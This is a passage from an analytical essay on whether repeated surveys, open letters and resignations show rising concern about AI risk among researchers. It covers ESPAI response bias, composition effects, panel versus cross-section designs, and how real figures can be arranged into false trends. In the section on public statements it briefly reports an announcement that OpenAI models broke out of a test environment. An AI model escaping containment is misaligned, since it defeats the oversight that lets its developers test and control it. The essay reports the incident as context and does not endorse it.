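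Real researchers argue, publish their data and sometimes enjoy disagreeing, which brings private evidence into the open and makes cascades less likely. Some also have much better evidence than others, and their worry can count for a lot even if they come to it late. If the eleventh researcher had evidence that is right nine times out of ten, it could outweigh the 4 to 1 odds from the cascade, and this researcher would disagree with the others if that evidence pointed the other way. Their worry would therefore raise the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%.

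The reason a researcher became worried about AI gives a reader some idea of how seriously to take the change of view. A researcher who became worried after testing a system adds evidence, while one who became worried because respected colleagues were worried mostly repeats theirs. Readers can't distinguish the two from a survey that records only whether people are worried.

### Fashion or new evidence

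A sceptic can go further and say that the trend is only a fashion that a few famous people have made respectable. Landrum and Slater discuss a related objection to consensus messages, which is that how a consensus forms matters more than how many people share it. They quote John Cook, who wrote that our understanding of climate change rests on measurements, "not a show of hands".

The obvious reply is that AI researchers have had a lot of new evidence to respond to. The systems they study keep improving, and Carlsmith describes people becoming much more worried after using a new model such as GPT-4. On this view, researchers change their minds together because they have seen the same evidence, as doctors might change their advice after a large trial.

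The reply is a good one, but it limits how much the researchers' reactions add. If a thousand researchers react to the same model, their reactions are closer to a thousand readings of one piece of evidence than to a thousand separate pieces. That many readings make it unlikely that everyone has misread the evidence, but they don't make the evidence itself any stronger. A member of the public who has used the model and already become more worried should also be careful not to count the same evidence again when the researchers report their own alarm.

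Several signs could help show whether fashion or evidence is making researchers more worried. Fashion spreads through contact, so it should reach researchers in the same cities and companies first, while evidence should also persuade people who work far apart. Researchers who respond to evidence should be able to name it, and they should become less worried when the news is good. A group whose worry rises after every development, good or bad, probably isn't learning from any of them. Carlsmith applies this standard to his own fears, writing that if his future self meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than expected, he should take that reaction just as seriously as if he had found it more frightening.

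None of these tests is conclusive. A new model can start a fashion as well as supply evidence, and fashion may have distorted the earlier figure rather than the later one. If researchers used to hide their fears because colleagues would laugh, a rise in stated worry could mean that they have become more honest without becoming more worried. In that case, the current figure would be accurate and the earlier one too low.

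A reader can give the trend some weight without settling the question. How much weight depends on how likely the rise would have been if the risk weren't serious. Suppose the earlier reader, who gives a serious risk a 10% chance, thinks worry among researchers would be 90% likely to rise if the risk were serious.

| Chance that worry would rise even if the risk weren't serious | Reader's probability after learning of the rise |
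|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

The rise should barely change the estimate of someone who thinks fashion alone would almost certainly have produced it, but it should more than triple the estimate of someone who thinks researchers rarely follow fashions. Both calculations assume that the rise really happened.

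## Whether repeated surveys show a growing share of worried AI researchers

To show that a growing share of AI researchers are worried, someone has to ask the same kind of people the same question at least twice and get replies from a similar mix of them each time. If worried researchers are more likely to reply in one year than in another, for example, the share of respondents who are worried can change even if researchers' opinions haven't.

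ESPAI comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, and the results of its first three rounds are mixed. The share of researchers who want AI safety research prioritized more rose a lot between 2016 and 2022, but the share who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance fell between 2022 and 2023.

### More worried people or a larger share

Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 3,000 researchers while the share who are worried stays at 40%. The number of worried researchers triples, from 400 to 1,200, so a campaigner could truthfully say that more and more researchers are worried. The number of unworried researchers also triples, from 600 to 1,800, and a sceptic could just as truthfully point to that growth.

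In a more extreme case, the number of worried ESPAI respondents nearly quadrupled from 2022 to 2023 while their share fell by ten points. Grace and colleagues report that 48% of the 559 people who answered the question in 2022, or about 268, gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023, 38% of 2,704 people did, or about 1,028. The number rose because AI Impacts had invited far more people.

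Most people who read that "more and more AI experts are worried" probably take it to mean a larger share. The share also matters more when the experts' worry is meant as evidence, because the number of worried experts can rise just because the field grows, which is no new reason for concern. The number is more useful for purposes such as estimating how many people might want to work on AI safety.

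### A rise in which nobody changes their mind

A share can also rise through a composition effect. Suppose 30% of researchers at universities are worried, and 50% of those at companies. If the field is split evenly between the two, 40% of all researchers are worried. If companies then grow until they employ 80% of the field, the total becomes

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%.

The share of AI researchers who are worried could rise by six points without any researcher becoming more or less worried, if the profession's membership changed. The profession would then be more worried than it used to be, but readers would be wrong to conclude that new results had alarmed researchers.

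A change in the field's composition can also hide a real rise in worry. Suppose the worried share rises by four points in both groups, to 34% and 54%, while universities grow to 80% of the field. The overall share would then be 38%, two points lower than at the start.

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, so it can't fully distinguish researchers changing their minds from changes in who is surveyed. Each round goes to people who have published recently, which brings in new doctoral students and leaves out anyone who has moved to a company that doesn't publish. In 2022 AI Impacts also recontacted people who had completed earlier surveys to compare the same researchers over time, but the main results come from the cross-sections.

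### The results from 2016 to 2023

The table below combines figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round; AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022); and the later article by Grace and colleagues. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the first two rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

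| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Where they had published | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Response rate | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave that outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
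| Wanted a higher priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| People who answered the question about priority | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

Two cells are empty because the 2016 paper gives only medians for its question about outcomes. Other sources give slightly different figures for the question about safety research. AI Impacts' own summary has 69% for 2022, and one later paper has 47% for 2016. These differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

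The clearest change is in the last measure. Respondents said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". To see how much of the rise from 49% to 70% could be luck in who happened to answer, one first calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 167 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,329) = 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

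A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true rise is probably between 13 and 29 points. The same method gives intervals for the shorter periods and for the share who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

| Measure | Period | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher priority for safety research | 2016 to 2022 | 19 points up | 10 to 28 points up |
| Higher priority for safety research | 2022 to 2023 | 2 points up | 4 points down to 8 points up |
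| Higher priority for safety research | 2016 to 2023 | 21 points up | 13 to 29 points up |
| At least 10% for an "extremely bad" outcome | 2022 to 2023 | 10 points down | 5 to 15 points down |

Nearly all of the rise happened by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT launched that November. The figure barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when AI became front-page news and two widely signed letters warned of its dangers. The rise came from the strongest answer, "much more", which went from 14% to 33% between 2016 and 2022, while "more" stayed at 35% and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%.

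A campaigner could turn this into an accurate trend message: "In 2016, 49% of AI researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2022 it was 68%, and in 2023 it was 70%." The message satisfies Cialdini's rule of three data points and gives the current level, which is a majority.

However, respondents could want more safety research without fearing catastrophe. The examples they read included work on long-term existential risks, but also policy research on spreading the benefits of AI and research on making algorithms easier to understand. Someone who worries only about unreliable medical software could easily answer "much more". The answers are also harder to compare over time because respondents judged safety research against its current priority. If society gave safety research more priority in 2023 than in 2016, a researcher who gave the same answer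 in both years wanted it to have a higher priority in 2023 than before.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds. This is weak evidence that researchers' fears didn't change, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay the same when their views shift slightly.

In 2022, 48% of respondents answered at least 10%, and the median answer was 5%. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. In 2023, the share answering at least 10% fell by ten points to 38%, but about 58% answered at least 5%, so the median stayed at 5%.

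The mean, which uses everyone's exact answer, fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues note that the average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad combined, fell slightly. Some of the drop in the mean may therefore reflect researchers making less extreme predictions in general, rather than becoming less worried about AI.

The main change between 2016 and 2022 was that the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, fell from 20% to 10%. The median for an extremely bad outcome did not change. A campaigner could therefore more accurately say that researchers had become less optimistic than that they had become more afraid.

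Other repeated questions broadly fit the same pattern of a rise after 2016 and then little change. One was about an argument by computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents rated this problem as more important in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who called it at least "very important" fell from 58% to 54%, and the share who put it "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%. However, slightly fewer researchers in 2023 thought that other people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research (55%, down from 59% in 2022).

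A researcher could reasonably become more worried because the danger may be closer, but none of these questions measures that. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. The question about extremely bad outcomes covers the long run, so a researcher who still gives disaster a 5% chance, but now thinks it would come within their lifetime, would give the same answer as before.

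### Whether the samples are comparable

The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 might have changed the results. The original two, NeurIPS and ICML, are large machine learning conferences. Among the new venues, ICLR is a similar conference, JMLR is a journal, and AAAI and IJCAI are conferences covering a wider range of AI research. If researchers who published at the new venues were much less worried, adding them would lower the overall share of worried researchers even if nobody had become less worried.

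The published figures make this unlikely. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If their share giving at least 10% had stayed at 48%, the share among everyone else would have to be about 24% to bring the total down to 38%:

0.58 × 48% + 0.42 × 24% = 38%.

Researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML would then be twice as likely as the others to give catastrophe a substantial chance. But Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so adding the new venues can explain little of the fall. For the same reason, adding them probably didn't hide a large rise in support for safety research.

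Differences in dropout could also distort the comparison between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 73% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. The question about outcomes went to everyone, but only 559 of 738 respondents (76%) answered it in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 (97%) in 2023. If the people who left were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 figure of 48% is too high.

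If everyone who left before answering would have given less than 10%, the share would have been 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, with no fall. That extreme assumption is hard to believe, since people also abandon surveys because they are bored or busy. If those who left were half as likely as the others to give at least 10%, the fall would be about 5 points instead of 10. Worry probably did fall on this measure, but the interval of 5 to 15 points understates the uncertainty about the size of the fall because it allows only for sampling error.

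Changes in who replied could also explain the fall. Suppose the true share had been 38% in both years. If worried researchers had been 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in 2022, and equally likely in 2023, the survey would have shown this fall. The rise in support for more safety research is much harder to explain this way, because supporters would have to go from being as likely as others to reply in 2016 to being 2.4 times as likely in 2023.

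### Criticism of ESPAI and the replies to it

The most common criticism of ESPAI is that about 85% of the people it invites don't answer. Those who do may be unusually worried. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, posted in January 2024, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. If 200 of 1,100 researchers are worried, and 30% of the worried ones and 10% of the others reply, the survey receives 60 worried answers and 90 unworried ones. The reported share of worried researchers is then 40%, when the true figure is 18%.

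Christiano thought such a correction would be significant but found a threefold difference implausibly large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so researchers could hardly have known that the survey covered catastrophe. Grace makes the same point in AI Impacts' FAQ, and adds that about 15% of those who open the survey leave without answering anything. They can see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

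To get more replies, AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. In 2022, a single invitation got a response rate of 8% or 9%, and reminders raised it to about 17%. Grace argues that 15% is normal or good for a survey of this size, citing a 2003 analysis that predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similarly sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. ESPAI's response rate compares well with others in its field, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

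Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to take a survey because they fear such machines, and their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't create the 5% median, but weaker evidence about the share of worried researchers, because that share can move by ten points or more while the median stays at 5%.

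In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines. If all of them gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and none of them belonged in the sample, the share giving it at least 10% would be about 31% without them, instead of 38%. These respondents could therefore have inflated the figure somewhat, but they can't have produced most of it.

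Some people also refuse because they dislike the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Based on a small informal poll, Grace estimates that people with such motives might make up as much as a tenth of those who don't answer, though she considers that unlikely. Even if they made up a tenth and none of them were worried, the true share in 2023 would be about 35%, only three points below the published one.

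Dietterich objected mainly to the wording. Some questions tell respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, which many researchers doubt. Someone who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and that disaster would have a 10% chance if they did, sees only a 5% chance of disaster by that route. A report that leaves out the assumption can therefore make researchers sound more worried than they are.

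However, ESPAI also includes questions about extinction that don't make this assumption, and they didn't produce lower numbers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The share who put the chance at about 10% or more was 47% for disasters caused by AI advances in general, 51% for those caused by a failure to control AI, and 41% for those within the next hundred years. Grace adds that half of all respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before extinction came up.

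Those three figures are also inconsistent. The median estimate was 10% for a disaster caused by losing control of AI but only 5% for a disaster caused by AI in any way. The second category includes the first, so it must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the shares from four similar questions in one year ranged from 38% to 51%, a wider spread than the whole change between 2022 and 2023.

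Another doubt is whether researchers who answer "5%" mean a one in twenty chance. In one study, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone whose true guess is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She concedes that it isn't clear which disasters respondents have in mind as "extremely bad" outcomes, and that some mentioned outcomes other than extinction. That could affect a trend if researchers came to picture different disasters over the years.

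Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and to AI Impacts' links with people who worry about existential risk. Grace answers that funding for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. In 2022 she tried invitations with different affiliations and logos and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she describes this as far from a careful experiment.

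Most of these criticisms matter more for a single figure than for a trend. If ESPAI attracts worried researchers to the same degree every year, or uses the same alarming wording, both figures will be too high but the change between them will be roughly right. A bias has to grow or shrink to create a false trend, so differences between rounds, such as the number of people who quit halfway in 2022, matter more here than the low response rate that critics usually mention.

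### A survey from 2019 that doesn't fit the series

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. They changed many of the ESPAI questions, including the definition of human-level AI, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's.

| | 2016 | 2019, different wording | 2022 | 2023 |
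|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted a higher priority for AI safety | 49% | 68% | 68% | 70% |

Someone could use the first row to claim that researchers' fears more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, or the second row to claim that nothing changed in those years, because the whole rise in support for safety research had happened by 2019. Neither claim is reliable, though both come from the same surveys.

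Different definitions of safety probably explain part of the difference. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports the 2019 answers on safety, describes it as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving" as their operators intend, which almost any engineer wants. ESPAI defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, and excludes safety gains that come only from making systems more capable. Even in 2016, researchers might have supported safety research more readily under the 2019 definition.

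### The 2024 round and a new majority

In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round had 1,200 more respondents.

"Sooner" suggests that forecasts of advanced AI moved closer again. "Unsafe" is harder to interpret, since researchers could describe AI as unsafe in 2024 without being more worried than in 2023. The figure to compare is the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which was 38% in 2023. If about 1,500 people answered that question in 2024, sampling error alone would not usually produce a change of three points or more in either direction. A 45% share would be good evidence of a rise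 since 2023, but would still be below the 48% of 2022.

In November 2026, the news site Digital Journal reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). Sandle presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

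The obvious comparison is with ESPAI, where about 35% of respondents preferred a slower pace in 2023, but the two results, as reported, are based on different questions. ESPAI's respondents chose the pace that would make them most *optimistic*, assuming that any change would affect every project equally, and stopping wasn't one of the choices. A rise from 35% to more than half in three years would be rapid, though AI has advanced enough in that time to make it plausible.

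Each difference could affect the result. A researcher who wants to slow the most advanced systems but not medical AI could say so more easily in a question about frontier development. Someone who would support a slowdown only if every country joined in might choose "slower" in ESPAI, which removes the fear of losing a race, but oppose a slowdown in a question that doesn't. Adding the option to stop could also attract people who think a slowdown alone is pointless. These effects work in different directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

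The sample matters just as much, since safety specialists tend to worry more than the field as a whole. Sandle's summary doesn't give the sample or the wording, and a campaigner would need both before presenting the result as the view of AI researchers in general. Even then, the result would be a static figure unless someone asked a similar group the same question at another time.

The new result makes it harder to describe worried researchers simply as a minority. In 2023, ESPAI had already found that most respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more and that most supported more safety research. A campaigner can cite either finding without mentioning a trend. A trend message would be most useful for the share who put the chance at 10% or more, which was only a minority, but the two comparable figures show that share falling.

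## What other surveys, open letters and resignations add

Most people have never read ESPAI and probably get their impression of what AI researchers think from headlines about other surveys, open letters and resignations. These are informative, but mostly about what some researchers think at one moment, and people can easily mistake a series of them for a trend.

### Three surveys with three different questions

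*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, 36% agreed at least weakly that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Some respondents objected that the comparison with nuclear war was too strong, so more might have agreed with a milder statement.

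The 36% comes from a survey of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of everyone who qualified. The researchers recruited them through a mailing list, a conference, personal emails and social media. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

The University College London survey, in which 3% of researchers put existential risk first, is much larger. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

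The team then sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, sometimes putting one answer into two or three. With so many categories, each one's share was low. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of answers, and existential risk in 3.4%. But the team could also have put fears about advanced AI under "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 10.4% of answers, about the same share as malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

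Merging categories would also raise the share of answers about other concerns. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so existential risk remains a minority concern however the answers are sorted. Respondents were also fairly positive about AI as a whole, with 87% thinking its benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% thinking the risks are greater. People in the 87% may still see large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

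The teams that ran this survey and ESPAI have criticised each other's methods. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with ESPAI's 15%, and left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They explain that they left out completed questionnaires from people who had not ticked a consent form. Their main objection to ESPAI is that treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

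Both criticisms are reasonable, but Grace's is about who answered and the London team's is about what to ask. ESPAI is the better source on how likely researchers think extinction is, and the London survey is better on what they are thinking about.

The third survey has the highest figure and the smallest sample. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in 2025, Severin Field reports emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and getting 111 responses. Of the respondents, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's own table has 77%). With so few respondents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 70% to 86%.

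Field also invited people from an AI safety fellowship, and safety researchers made up 9% of respondents. That is too few to explain the high figure, because even if all of them agreed with the statement, agreement among everyone else would still be about 76%.

A better explanation is that the statement is easy to accept. Of the same respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does science better than the best human scientists, is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Since 77% and 43% total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are overstated. These views are compatible, just as a civil engineer might think newspapers exaggerate the danger of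 bridges collapsing and still expect other engineers to worry about it.

### How to make a false trend from real surveys

The table below lists these results by date, along with ESPAI's 2023 figure and the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026. Field doesn't give a survey date, so the table uses the year of publication.

| Year | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
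| 2022 | Language researchers | Found a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible | 36% |
| 2023 | ESPAI respondents | Gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance | 38% |
| 2024 | London survey respondents | Named existential risk as their main worry | 3% |
| 2025 | Field's respondents | Thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% |
| 2026 | AI researchers in the November survey | Favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development | Over half |

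A campaigner could use the first, second and fourth rows to write that the share of worried AI researchers rose from 36% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 and 78% in 2025, which would satisfy Cialdini's rule of three data points. A sceptic could use the second and third rows to write that worry fell from 38% to 3% in a year. Because the London team published its paper almost two years after collecting the answers, the sceptic could also use publication dates to write that worry fell from 78% in 2025 to 3% in 2026.

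All of these percentages are accurate, but they could differ even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and wants colleagues to take it seriously, but worries more about deepfakes, would count as worried in the 2022, 2023 and 2025 surveys but not in the London survey.

Comparing probabilities from different studies can be just as misleading. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), respondents to a study published that July gave a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic in the next five years, such as causing a million deaths. A few weeks earlier, another group of experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The second group was forecasting the deaths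 of over 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, which is a far higher bar than one million, so the two figures shouldn't be presented as a more than sixtyfold rise in one summer.

The first article's headline also refers to "one in five" scientists thinking that AI could become dangerous. That is different from scientists giving a 20% chance of catastrophe. If every scientist gave that estimate, all of them would see a substantial risk, not one in five.

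Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a question about extinction. The median answer to nearly the same question in ESPAI was 5%.

Any of these surveys could serve as a baseline for measuring a trend if someone repeated it. For example, asking language researchers about nuclear-level catastrophe again, with the same wording and the same rule for who qualifies, would allow a comparison with 2022, before chatbots became popular.

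### A panel that returns to the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed to detect changes of mind because it has regularly questioned the same experts since the summer of 2025. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate.

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how many of them changed their minds, which ESPAI's repeated cross-sections can't. Suppose the share of worried people in a group of 100 researchers rises from 40% to 45%. Five people could have started to worry while nobody stopped, or 25 could have started while 20 stopped. Two separate samples would look the same in both cases. A message that a certain share of researchers "have started to worry" is about changes in individuals, so it needs evidence from a panel, or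 at least from a survey that asks people what they used to think.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's first repeated question, which asked panelists in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 to forecast AI's impact on society by 2040. They answered on a scale that ranks technologies by how much they change the world. Both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact the second time. This is good evidence that experts' expectations are changing, but it doesn't show that they are more worried, because the question wasn't about risk and a large impact can be good, as electricity's was.

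The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophe in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause one under slow progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers and the overall figures from the institute's later article.

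| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | – |

The institute's report on this wave gives no earlier answers to these questions, so the results are a baseline and can't yet show a trend. The same experts were much more worried about smaller disasters, giving a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

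The table does suggest one way in which worry could grow. Suppose an expert agrees with the medians for 2050 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. Ignoring anything in between, their overall risk is

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

If, after seeing new models, the expert comes to think rapid progress is as likely as slow progress, the risk rises to 3%. The expert has become more worried without deciding that any particular kind of AI is more dangerous. Panelists did come to expect a larger impact from AI, so some may well have become more worried in this way, but confirming it would require a second round of risk questions.

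Even then, the panel's average would not be the average of AI researchers, because its experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. People who forecast AI regularly probably think about it more than their colleagues, which could change their views. Some will also drop out over the years. If those who leave out of boredom are also the least worried, the average level of worry among the rest will rise, although the institute can check for this by comparing only people who answered both times.

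### Public statements and resignations since 2023

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his departure as the first of several safety-related departures and statements. The same month, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* recounts, many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it.

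OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and another senior employee, Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from the safeguards team at Anthropic, another leading AI company, warning that "the world is in peril".

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a joint statement after OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment. The signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worry that AI may soon do AI research itself, and that progress could then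 outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is weaker than asking for a slowdown. Some news reports overstated the request, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signers did want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms".

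On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days.

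Several researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced AI, added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, a third researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

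Paul Christiano, who criticised the ESPAI estimates in 2024, later described a change of view. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### What a list of signatures can show

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on 28 July and later had 1,171. It would be literally true to report that "a growing number of AI company employees want tools to slow AI down", but the increase isn't evidence of growing concern. People keep adding their names to any petition and have little reason to remove them, so the total wouldn't fall even if concern did.

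Comparing one statement with another doesn't help much either. The 2023 statement was about extinction, while the 2026 one was about tools for controlling the pace of research. The second was also for a different group, employees of AI companies, including some who weren't researchers. A later statement can attract more names because it has a milder request or a better-organised mailing list, even if no one has become more worried.

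The total also doesn't show what share of the people who could have signed did so. The 1,171 people who signed the July statement would be about 12% of 10,000 potential signers but about 2% of 50,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have been on holiday, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement. A survey such as ESPAI also has many people who don't answer, but it at least counts the unworried people who do.

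People who sign statements or resign may be unusual even within the industry. In Field's survey, the small group of industry respondents was the most inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Both surveys cover companies of all kinds, so staff at the few leading ones may be more worried. But someone who knew only the July statement might wrongly assume that most of the industry feels the same way as its signatories.

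Some people also appear more than once in this evidence. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024, moved to Anthropic and signed the July 2026 statement. Treating his resignation and signature as two signs of growing alarm would count the same person twice, and he was already alarmed in 2024.

The list of names shows that at least 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including some who run them, were willing to say publicly that the world may need a way to slow AI research. This refutes the idea that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI. It is a static fact, though, which a campaigner can use without claiming a trend.

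### Voiced and held concern

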